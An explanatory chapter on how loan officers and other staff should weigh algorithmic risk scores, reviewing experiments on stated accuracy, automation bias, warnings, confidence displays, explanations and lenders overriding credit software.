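1. Read the file and note a provisional decision before looking at the output, if the software allows it.
2. Check the main facts. If the file lists a debt that the applicant has repaid, correct it and run the system again before going further.
3. Find the chance of default for this applicant. Use a calibrated score if there is one, and otherwise the predictive value of the output for similar applicants.
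4. Compare that chance with the lender's threshold. The lender should set the threshold and write it down, because individual officers should not each decide how bad a wrongful refusal is.
5. If the comparison and the provisional decision agree, go ahead. If they differ, look for a specific fact that the system lacks or a known weakness in how it handles such cases. Without either, go with the comparison.
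6. If there is such a reason and it is strong enough to move the risk across the threshold, depart from the comparison and record why. If a call or a document could supply the reason, check first, provided that the likely gain is greater than the cost of checking.

An officer doing a formal human review under Colorado's new law has to weigh the primary evidence, so she cannot stop at step 5 merely because she has found no reason to disagree.

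A caseworker who receives a fraud flag can use the same steps, using the agency's threshold for each action. At step 4 he will usually find that the flag justifies asking the claimant a question but not stopping payments, so payments should continue while he waits for the answer.

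## How people misjudge a stated accuracy

A loan officer following the procedure above has to give the system's published performance the right weight, which people rarely do in experiments. Many rely too little on accurate systems, some rely too much on poor ones, and seeing a few mistakes can influence people more than the results of a test on hundreds of cases.

### What people expect before they see a figure

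Most applicants never see an accuracy figure, so they have to guess. To study these guesses, Rebitschek and colleagues added questions to a representative household survey of 3,086 people in Germany. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people and say how many SCHUFA would mistakenly rate as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. They asked similar questions about false alarms, and about systems that predict reoffending, select job applicants and judge whether insured people live healthily.

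Respondents thought about one in four of the systems' decisions was wrong, but would accept error rates of only about 5 to 7%. The gap between the estimated and acceptable error rates was 14 percentage points for credit scoring and reached 21 points for reoffenders whom COMPAS fails to flag. Respondents did not expect computers to be much better or worse than human experts.

To compare these guesses with the real systems, the researchers converted each respondent's two error rates into an AUC. For example, a guess of 20% for both kinds of error gave an AUC of 0.80. SCHUFA's reported AUC was 0.81, which 45.5% of respondents clearly overrated and 33.0% clearly underrated. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.68, which 61.0% overrated and 24.9% underrated.

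The average guess about SCHUFA converted to an AUC of 0.80, which looks very close to the actual 0.81, but the conversion makes the respondents look more accurate than they were. It gives any pair of error rates a lower AUC than a system with those rates would probably have. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, a system with an AUC of 0.81 has a false alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at least 53%, wherever the bank sets the threshold. Only the 33% of respondents whom the researchers classed as underrating SCHUFA guessed a total above 48%. On the bell-curve assumption, about two-thirds of respondents therefore overrated the score.

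People who overestimated SCHUFA's accuracy were more likely to have been to university. Those who underestimated it had about 500 euros a month less in household income and were more likely to have been unemployed in the past ten years. Rebitschek and colleagues suspect that educated people read exaggerated stories about AI more often, and say that the distrust among those who underestimated SCHUFA may be partly justified.

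The errors people said they would accept are also hard to reconcile with each other. On average, respondents would tolerate 58 false alarms among 979 good payers and one miss among 21 defaulters. In such a system, 20 of 78 flags would be right, or 26%. But when the researchers calculated the required predictive value for each respondent separately, the average was 63%, presumably because anyone who tolerates no false alarms is in effect requiring 100%. In the earlier SCHUFA example, fewer than one flag in five was right even at the strictest threshold.

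An accurately reported error rate will therefore disappoint most people who read it. An applicant who learns that a lender's software wrongly flags 10% of good payers may think this scandalous, because he would have accepted only about 6%. He should first ask how the lender would decide without the software. An underwriter working alone also turns away good payers, at a rate that nobody publishes.

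### Experiments that tell people the accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the largest experiments on stated accuracy. The researchers recruited 1,994 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about the two people on a date and predicted whether one of them would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

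Some participants got no information about the model's accuracy. Each of the others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in an earlier test. All participants saw the same predictions. The stated accuracies were true, because the researchers had built four models with those test results and picked dates on which the four agreed. Halfway through, each participant saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

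Before that screen, participants who had read 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure, even though 60% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin flip on evenly balanced cases. Perhaps people without a figure already assume an accuracy in that range. The German respondents, asked about quite different systems, guessed that about a quarter of outputs were wrong.

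Participants also responded too weakly to high figures. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that participants' final decisions in this experiment agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they had no figure, and only about 80% of the time when the figure was 90% or 95%. When participants without a figure initially disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time. As shown earlier, a person who follows a 90% accurate system 80% of the time can at best match its accuracy, and only by rejecting every wrong output.

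The stated accuracy mattered less after people saw the feedback screen. It explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer before the screen, and 1.4% afterward. He et al. describe the effect as cancelled out, but this is an overstatement because Yin et al. still found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. In the first, with 757 participants, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. The stated accuracy (60% or 90%) still affected people who had seen the model get every date right, but made no detectable difference to those who had seen 55%. In the second, with 1,042 participants, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the observed accuracy was 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone then received the same predictions for the last 20 dates. Observed accuracy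 affected reliance at both stated levels. This time the stated accuracy also affected people who had seen 55%, probably because the two stated figures were further apart.

He and colleagues asked 281 people, recruited through the website Prolific, to accept or reject ten loan applications. Each application gave twelve facts, such as the applicant's income, credit history and the size of the loan. Participants decided, saw an automated system's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the 75% figure along with a comparison to something familiar.

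Reading the system's stated accuracy made no significant difference to how often participants decided correctly. Those who read it got 55% of the final decisions right, against 54% for those who didn't. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always copied it would have scored 70%.

Participants agreed with the system about 70% of the time, which nearly matched its accuracy, but they agreed more often when it was wrong. Their overall score of 52% implies that they followed about 65% of the correct recommendations and nearly 80% of the incorrect ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen several hard applications, and in a pilot study 20 people without any advice got only 43% right. A wrong recommendation was therefore more likely than a right one to match what the participant already thought.

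The two experiments don't contradict each other. Yin and colleagues found a response only at 90% and above, and He and colleagues tested only 75%, partly because they wanted participants to be unsure whether to follow the system. A lender that tells its officers "the system is 75% accurate" should probably not expect that to change anything.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether people adjust to a system's real performance. Participants on Mechanical Turk predicted either whether borrowers would repay or whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, with help from a risk score. The researchers tried several ways of presenting the score and organising the task. Almost all of them made people's predictions more accurate, but under every one, in both settings, participants were poor at judging how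 accurate they or the system had been, and did not rely on the system more when it performed better.

### Whether higher stakes help

Yin and colleagues tested whether people use accuracy figures more carefully when more depends on the decision. They paid half their participants an extra 10 cents for each correct final answer, which could add up to $4 over 40 dates, compared with a flat fee of $1.50. The bonus had no significant effect on how often people followed the model, before or after the feedback, or on how much they said they trusted it.

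The researchers warn that a doctor making a life-or-death decision might behave differently, and a test with a 4-dollar reward can't settle that. The result could plausibly still hold for larger sums, because a reward for being right motivates people to try harder but doesn't help them see which predictions are wrong. In their own study, He and colleagues also paid a bonus of 10 pence for each correct decision, but they offered it to every participant, so the study can't show whether the bonus helped.

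Stakes seem to matter when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* describes an experiment in which people used an AI model to help judge whether statements were true. Participants tended to reject its confident predictions, especially predictions that someone was lying, which the article's headline attributes to a reluctance to accuse people. Those whose model was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time, the same as if they had overridden about one prediction in six at random.

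The German survey had similar results. Respondents with higher incomes would accept fewer errors in credit scoring, and people who had recently been unemployed were more willing to let software approve unsuitable job applicants. Both groups appear to have considered which mistakes could affect them.

A bonus for accuracy makes it more expensive both to accuse someone falsely of lying and to believe a lie, but the false accusation feels worse. An officer who hates refusing honest applicants may have good moral reasons, but she shouldn't treat a reliable flag as unreliable because of them. She should instead use them to decide how likely it must be that an applicant is lying before she refuses. If they also affect her estimate of that likelihood, she counts the harm of a wrongful refusal twice.

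### Do people misunderstand percentages?

Suspecting that "75% accurate" meant too little to participants, He and colleagues tried analogies. They told some people that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, and others that it was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid or the punctuality of French trains. The analogies lowered the share of decisions participants got right from 55%, among those who saw only the percentage, to 48%.

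Their comments suggest why. One had never taken a French train, and another thought forecasts were usually wrong and so thought the same of the system. An analogy brings in the reader's opinion of the thing compared, which may be further from 75% than their interpretation of the number alone. Of the 57 people who disliked the analogies, 14 said the percentage was clear enough by itself.

A second study gave 248 new participants all three analogies in turn. They rated their familiarity with weather forecasts at 5.1 out of 6 and with French trains at 1.7, but relied on the system equally with both analogies. People who considered themselves good with numbers did not rely on it more appropriately. A general tendency to trust automated systems was the only personal trait that consistently correlated with greater reliance, and the correlation was modest.

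He and colleagues conclude from this that poor understanding of the figure is not the reason people rely too little on the system, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. They measured numeracy by asking people how good they were with numbers, which is a doubtful method if people are suspected of overrating themselves. They also did not test whether anyone understood what 75% accuracy implies. Someone can know that 75% means three in four and still not see that they should usually defer to the system when they disagree with it.

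People's weak response to 60% and similar responses to 90% and 95% also seem to come from trouble with the numbers. A system that is 95% accurate makes half as many mistakes as one that is 90% accurate, which is easy to overlook when both figures sound excellent. The wording may matter too, since "95% correct" probably sounds better than the equivalent "5% incorrect". The officer can guard against both problems by writing each figure as a count of right and wrong decisions. For 200 files, the change from 90% to 95% is then a change from "180 right and 20 wrong" to "190 right and 10 wrong", which makes the improvement obvious.

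A person using such a system should also write down how accurate she would be without it. In the loan experiment, guessing would have got half the answers right, so a system with 60% accuracy makes only a fifth fewer errors than guessing, and one with 90% accuracy makes four-fifths fewer. Among real applicants, approving everyone can be 98% accurate, so an overall accuracy of 90% should not impress her.

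### Overrating one's own ability

People may understand a stated accuracy and still ignore it because they think they can do better. In the first speed dating experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) were at least as accurate as the model over the first 20 dates. The other 96.6% would have done better by copying it, but before the feedback most of them kept their own answer in most disagreements with the model.

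Participants' reaction to the feedback is the best evidence that they had overrated themselves. Agreement with the model rose in every group, including those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and now learned that it had been right only 80% of the time. If people had been comparing the model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy, those groups should have relied on it less. They seem to have compared its observed accuracy with their own score, which was on the same screen and usually lower.

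The exception was participants who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. They did not start following it more, even if their own score was below 55%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the large gap between the stated and observed accuracy mattered more to these participants than how they compared with the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and everyone who saw the model's score also saw their own, so people may have reacted to something else on the screen.

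He and colleagues also blame the poor results in their loan experiment on overconfidence, citing the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. This is a reasonable guess, since people who score 43% unaided have little reason to reject advice that is right 75% of the time. But the researchers never asked participants how well they thought they were doing, so they cannot show that overconfidence was the cause. Green and Chen found that people judged their own accuracy poorly, which supports the idea but does not prove it for this experiment.

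As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that people make their own predictions before using the system and find out how good they are. A loan officer can do the first part by noting a provisional decision on each file. Checking those decisions is harder because defaults take months or years to appear.

She could get an answer sooner by testing herself on old loans. A colleague picks 50 that defaulted and 50 that were repaid, removes the outcomes and the system's outputs, and asks her to decide on each. She then compares her false alarm and miss rates with the system's on the same files. The result will be rough, and it covers only people who got a loan. The colleague also needs to check that the developer didn't use those loans to build the model, which would give the system an unfair advantage. Even so, if she misses 25 defaulters and the system misses ten, she has some evidence that the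 system is better than she is at spotting them, which she couldn't have got from the manual.

A total score is probably more useful for this than a comment on each file. As He and colleagues point out, feedback after each decision did little for Green and Chen's participants, while a summary halfway through changed behaviour in the speed dating experiments. One outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was sound. If an officer approves someone with a 5% risk of default and he defaults, she may have been unlucky rather than wrong.

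### The pull of observed errors

A mistake the officer has seen for herself is more vivid than a percentage in a manual. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that watching an algorithm err can put people off it even when it outperforms the human alternative. By contrast, most of Yin and colleagues' participants learned that the model had made four mistakes in 20 predictions and then relied on it more. But they saw this total beside their own score and did not learn which predictions had been wrong.

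*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) offers an explanation of why some errors damage trust more than others. In its model, people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it would be for a person, so they take success at a hard task as strong evidence of ability and failure at an easy one as strong evidence of incompetence. Suppose the lender's software misreads the date on a payslip. A person who did that would seem careless, and a loan officer might reasonably doubt the rest of their work. But the software may use separate components to read dates and rank borrowers, so the same mistake could reveal little about the score.

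The more surprising a run of errors is, the more it should change the officer's mind. All the participants in the first speed dating experiment saw four errors in 20. For each stated accuracy, the table shows the probability of a result at least that far from the expected number of errors, in the same direction, if that accuracy were true.

| Stated accuracy | Errors to expect in 20 cases | How likely the observed result is |
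|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 5% chance of four or fewer |
| 70% | 6 | 24% chance of four or fewer |
| 90% | 2 | 13% chance of four or more |
| 95% | 1 | 1.6% chance of four or more |

Participants who had read that the model was 70% or 90% accurate had little reason to revise that figure. Those who had read 95% had good reason to doubt it, and those who had read 60% had some reason to think the model was more accurate than stated. In the later experiments, participants who had read 90% and saw nine errors in 20 were right to discount the claim, because a 90% accurate system would make that many errors in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 20.

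The officer can also combine the stated accuracy with her own count. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 people. A model that was right about 450 of them and then about 16 of the next 20 has been right in about 466 of 520 cases, or 89.6%. Twenty new cases barely change the estimate if they resemble the test cases. If they don't, perhaps because the bank has started lending to students, her own count may be the better guide to the new customers, and she should tell whoever maintains the model.

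She needs a tally to do any of this, because she will remember the embarrassing errors and forget the hundreds of files on which nothing went wrong. It should include every output whose result she has learned and note the kind of applicant, so that she can spot a weakness like the one with seasonal income.

### Whether disclosure is worth it

Part of the case for telling people a system's accuracy comes from *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment in which participants read game show transcripts and tried to tell truth from lies with an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and participants didn't know it, they did worse than they would have done alone. Telling them its accuracy brought them back to the level they would have reached alone. A good adviser improved their judgements whether or not they knew its accuracy.

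On this evidence, disclosure works mainly as a warning, since it protected people from a bad system but added little to a good one. Rebitschek and colleagues want more disclosure for a different reason: the public cannot sensibly debate these systems if it is wrong about how often they fail.

The other experiments suggest that disclosure is not enough. Stating an accuracy of 75% had no measurable effect on loan decisions, and stating 60% did not make people more cautious about speed dating predictions. Green and Chen also cite earlier research in which people relied on algorithms described as inaccurate, and trusted algorithms that were described as accurate but produced random information. A wrong or outdated figure can therefore do harm, because readers have no easy way to notice the error.

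One possible reason a warning worked for the game show but failed for the speed dates is that the poor adviser was less accurate than the participants, so ignoring it was clearly right, whereas a 60% accurate model might still beat someone who is unsure of their own answer. If so, a lender would do better to publish a comparison than a bare percentage. An officer who disagrees with the system could use a sentence such as "On the same 500 files, the system missed 20% of defaulters and our underwriters missed 35%" to decide whether to defer to it. No experiment described here tested such a sentence on loan officers, but it includes the comparison that the feedback screen provided and the stated figure lacked.

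Almost all of this evidence comes from people doing short tasks online for small payments. In the first loan experiment, participants were 27 years old on average, and 70% were women. None had to answer to a manager or meet the applicant, and Green and Chen warn that their results don't directly indicate what judges and loan officers do. The German survey has a far better sample, but it records opinions about systems that most respondents had never used.

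Professionals could be better at judging a stated accuracy, because they know the work, or worse, because years of experience without feedback can make people confident but not accurate. The speed of feedback probably does matter. Participants in the speed dating experiments learned the model's record within minutes, which soon reduced the influence of the stated figure. A loan officer may wait a year for her first useful results, so a misleading figure in her manual could affect her decisions for much longer.

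## Keeping staff from accepting wrong outputs

A loan officer can know how often a system is wrong and still accept its wrong outputs. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment in which people classified pictures of tissue samples with help from a simulated AI system. Most participants who received no warning noticed that the system made mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. They still accepted 35% of its wrong recommendations. People who did the task without the system got only 4% of the same cases wrong.

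### Why people accept wrong outputs

One reason staff accept wrong outputs is that they anchor on them, for example on the words "likely to default" on the loan officer's screen. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments and showed most of them a statistical model's predictions. For ordinary apartments, seeing the predictions cut the average error from $331,000 to under $250,000. But the model priced one apartment far too high because it had an unusual layout, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw that prediction made larger errors than people who had no model, and the researchers suspect anchoring.

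People also look for less evidence once they have an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' view that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. The equivalent in lending is a clearance, which gives the loan officer little reason to check the applicant's payslips.

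*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review, suggests that people accept automated answers because it takes the least effort, and reports that they tend to do so more under a heavy workload. The evidence on whether time pressure has the same effect is mixed. In a controlled experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that people under time pressure did not rely more on an aid that was 85% reliable. The task was fairly easy, and people were more accurate without the aid, so they had good reason not to rely on it. Earlier studies with much tighter deadlines and a highly reliable aid found that the aid could offset the effects of time pressure.

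People stop watching for errors when they are rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though they still caught fewer than people doing the job by hand. In the earlier loan example, an officer would read about 220 sound clearances for every bad one, and few people could stay alert through that, especially at the end of a shift.

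Blame probably matters too, although the experiments described here did not test it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests only that clinicians who accept a system's advice may be shifting responsibility for the decision onto the machine. A loan officer has a clear incentive to accept every flag. If she overrides one and the borrower defaults, the file shows that she approved the loan, but nobody finds out if she follows one and refuses someone who would have repaid.

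Training and experience do not remove the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports complacency in experts as well as novices. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which a language model influenced physicians' diagnoses even when it was wrong.

### Warnings about errors

The easiest countermeasure is to remind staff that the system makes mistakes, so that they check outputs they would otherwise accept. Showing this reminder on screen might also help a lender meet the AI Act's requirement that people overseeing high-risk systems can stay aware of automation bias.

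Vicente and Matute tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in each picture. The system recommended an answer for 60 pictures and was wrong on the ten that had one particular mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the system.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. These groups accepted 13%, 20% and 29% of the wrong recommendations respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant, so the wording may not matter.

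The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, without giving a figure. Among 198 participants, the warning cut the share of wrong recommendations they accepted from about 30% to 17%. In a repeat with 165 people using the system, it made almost no difference (32% with the warning and 35% without). The two experiments combined show a modest benefit, with 24% accepted with the warning and 32% without.

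The warning may do more for later decisions. In the repeat, after the system was switched off, people who had used it without a warning made its characteristic mistake in 24% of cases, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never used the system. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the system, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. An officer could pick up a system's mistakes in the same way and keep making them after the lender replaces it.

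Warnings cost almost nothing to add, and in these experiments they did not noticeably reduce people's accuracy when the system was right. However, participants could see the right answer in the picture, while a loan officer can't see in a file whether the applicant will repay. A general warning might therefore make her doubt right and wrong outputs equally. The second and third experiments also took about 14 minutes per person, which is too short to show whether people still notice a warning after a thousand files.

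### A confidence level for each case

Unlike a general warning, which applies to every output, a confidence level shows the officer which outputs to doubt more. A lender can use the calibrated score as the confidence level.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI system's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The system was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched the result on eight puzzles (high when it was right or low when it was wrong), was misleading on seven (the reverse), and was medium on five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence matched the result, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

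The table shows odds ratios comparing harmful responses to the advice with helpful ones. A ratio above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| System's stated confidence | Dropping a right answer for wrong advice, compared with keeping it | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, compared with correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

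When the system showed low confidence, people accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected its right advice more often than they accepted it. A display that reduces over-reliance can therefore greatly increase under-reliance if it understates how often the system is right.

A lender should not expect a gain of 20 points. Fregosi and colleagues call confidence calibrated when it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, which a real system could achieve only by detecting all its own mistakes. With a score that is calibrated in the usual sense, answers given a 90% chance of being right are still wrong one time in ten. The study also used different puzzles for matching and misleading confidence, and no group saw the advice without a confidence level, so it can't show whether displaying one helps.

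Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, compared AI advice shown with and without the system's confidence. They asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted photographs before and after seeing advice from one of three systems. With the most accurate system, displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the least accurate system, which was less accurate than people working alone, displaying confidence lowered those odds by 23% and made people more likely to change their answers. That system's confidence was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't separate the effects of poor accuracy and poor calibration.

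Showing a confidence level adds little work for staff, but the lender has to check regularly that the levels are well calibrated, because a misleading level may be worse than none.

### Explanations

An applicant may need an explanation to contest a refusal, and the officer also needs one to catch any mistake before she decides. But in experiments, seeing how the system reached its output often hasn't helped people catch mistakes, even though it ought to.

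In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether showing people a model's formula helps them correct its mistakes. Everyone given a model saw the same predicted apartment prices, but some also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers expected the formula to help people notice large mistakes, so they invented a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Seeing the formula made participants worse at correcting the mistake. Those who saw it valued the apartment at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.3 million for those who didn't. A repeat with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States gave a similar result.

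The simplest version of the formula helped people predict the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate.

The researchers think the extra detail may have distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, the formula did no detectable harm when a message marked the unusual apartments as possible outliers. A lender could show a similar message on files that its system handles badly, such as those with seasonal income. Unlike a general warning, this would give the officer a specific reason to doubt the output.

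A language model's written explanation of an output may be just as convincing when the output is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Some saw only an AI prediction, and others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, and an unplanned analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions.

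In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got opposite results on two kinds of puzzle. In the visual puzzles, students chose the missing picture in a pattern. The verbal puzzles were logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answer was right six times out of ten on both kinds. The table compares students who saw a language model's explanation with students who saw the AI's estimated probability for each possible answer.

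| Puzzle and support | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students shown explanations corrected far fewer wrong answers than students shown probabilities. But each group had only 20 people, and the differences in correction rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

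On the verbal puzzles, students with explanations did best on every measure and were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words are easier to follow when the problem is in words too. The probabilities were also less useful here, because the AI was often very confident in wrong answers.

An explanation is probably most useful to a loan officer when she can check it against the file. She can compare "three open loans totalling 14,000" with the credit report, and may find that the applicant repaid one of them two years ago, but "the applicant's profile suggests elevated risk" gives her nothing to check. A lender should ask its vendor for explanations that cite facts in the file.

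An organization should not judge explanations by whether staff like them. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered visual puzzles, saw the AI's answer and then read or saw an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49.8% before it and 48.8% after.

### Judging before seeing the output

The software can hide the output until the officer has recorded a provisional decision. That way she has to read the file first, and has her own view to compare with the output.

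The evidence for having staff answer before they see the system's output is mostly indirect. In one of the apartment experiments, people estimated each price before they saw the model's estimate, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting large mistakes. But this compares separate experiments, so something else may have caused the change. Everyone in Fregosi and colleagues' study also answered first, and some still gave up right answers for wrong advice, especially when the system's confidence was high.

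Giving an answer before seeing the AI's can make people stick to their own. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 students, those least confident in their first answer adopted a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time, while those most confident did so 36% of the time. Sticking to a first answer helps only if people have good reasons for their confidence.

The officer in the earlier example is right on 80 files out of 100, the system is right on 90, and they disagree on 26. If she always accepts the system's answer, she gets 90 right. If deciding first makes her keep her own view in half of the disagreements, and she can't tell which half to choose, she gets only 85 right. Deciding first therefore works best with a rule for settling disagreements, such as looking for a specific fact that the system lacks. It also takes time, because she has to read every file properly.

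### Forced reflection

Another option is to make the officer do something before she can accept an output, such as waiting 30 seconds, writing a reason or naming a fact that counts against it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. It is meant to interrupt the habit of clicking "accept".

The evidence here is thinner. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations made users think longer when they disagreed with a model. It suggests the extra time may be a sign of cognitive forcing, which other research has linked to less over-reliance. Marusich and colleagues cite a comparison by Bo and colleagues in which some measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

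Making staff spend longer on an output does not guarantee that they will think harder about it. Marusich and colleagues' participants took longest over the extremely persuasive explanations but were no more accurate. Asking a question that requires the officer to check the file, such as "Which entry in the credit report supports this flag?", is probably better than using a timer. Even a 30-second pause adds more than eight hours of staff time over 1,000 files.

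The lender should also require some effort from the reviewer whether she accepts a flag or overrides it. If accepting takes one click but overriding takes a written paragraph, the form encourages automation bias. The lender needs her reasons for overrides, but it could also ask for one line when she accepts a flag.

### The cost of doubting right outputs

Measures that make staff doubt wrong outputs can also make them doubt right ones, which are usually more common. On the visual puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected about 21 more of every 100 wrong answers than students shown explanations, but followed about eight fewer of every 100 right ones. Because the AI was right only 60% of the time, the students shown probabilities were slightly more accurate overall.

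If the same rates applied to an AI that was right 90% of the time, students would get about 72% right with probabilities and 77% with explanations. The two scores would be equal if the AI were right about 72% of the time. The differences behind this calculation may be due to chance, but the calculation shows why a lender can't assume that a measure that worked with a less accurate system will work with its own.

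Flags and clearances need separate treatment for the same reason. Nearly all the clearances in the loan example were right, so a measure that made the officer doubt flags and clearances equally would waste most of her effort on checking correct clearances.

### Frequent small decisions and rare grave ones

Staff may decide on store card limits or very small loans all day, and the gains on these decisions may not cover the cost of extra staff time. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also links over-reliance to repetitive work and pressure, so it is unwise to depend on staff staying constantly alert. For these decisions, the lender should put most of its effort into the software. The software can show a calibrated score, mark the kinds of file the system handles badly, and automate clear cases.

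Cohen and colleagues calculated how well partial automation would have worked on the visual puzzles. Their rule accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so a new test might show a smaller gain.

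A mistake in deciding a mortgage, setting bail or stopping someone's benefits matters much more than a few extra minutes of staff time. At the loan example's profit of 6 per 100 lent, a lender earns 12,000 by approving a good borrower for a 200,000 loan that would otherwise have been wrongly refused. For decisions like these, it makes sense to have the officer judge the case before seeing the system's output, give her an explanation she can check, and ask for a written reason whichever way she decides. If this adds ten minutes per file, the 114 flagged applications will take an extra 19 hours.

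However, if the lender sends her only flagged files, she knows the system's output before she opens them and can't form her own view first. The lender has to mix in cleared files without telling her which are which. Adding one cleared file for every flagged one would double the extra time to 38 hours, but she would then have to judge each applicant herself.

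## What happened when staff overrode systems

Most of the experiments described so far involved students or online participants with little money at stake. Researchers have also studied lenders, judges and doctors, with mixed results. Some lenders improved on the software's output, mainly for borrowers it had little data on, but nine in ten bail judges in one study did worse than the software when they overrode it.

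It is harder to tell at work than in an experiment whether an override was right. A lender that refuses an applicant the software approved never learns whether that person would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. Researchers have addressed this in several ways, but some of their results depend heavily on assumptions.

### Giving lenders more discretion

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a score. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later for goods. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose software scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. The average lender had more than 7,000 such customers, so its staff could not study each one closely.

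On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider on their screens that raised or lowered the recommended limit. They were instructed to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half saw the same screen as before. They could still lend more or less than the software recommended, except that some needed a manager's approval and others had to stick to the limit. The slider made it easier to depart from the recommendation because it changed the figure on the credit report that most lenders had to file with each loan.

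The gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that became overdue fell 13% more than in the other group, and they sent fewer loans to debt collectors. They moved credit from some customers to others, making many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and did not lend detectably more in total.

The larger increases fit the earlier loan example, in which the officer's judgement was most useful when she approved people the system had flagged. One restriction Tasche lists, letting bank staff only worsen a rating, would have prevented these increases. The experiment does not show whether the increases or the cuts did more to reduce late payment.

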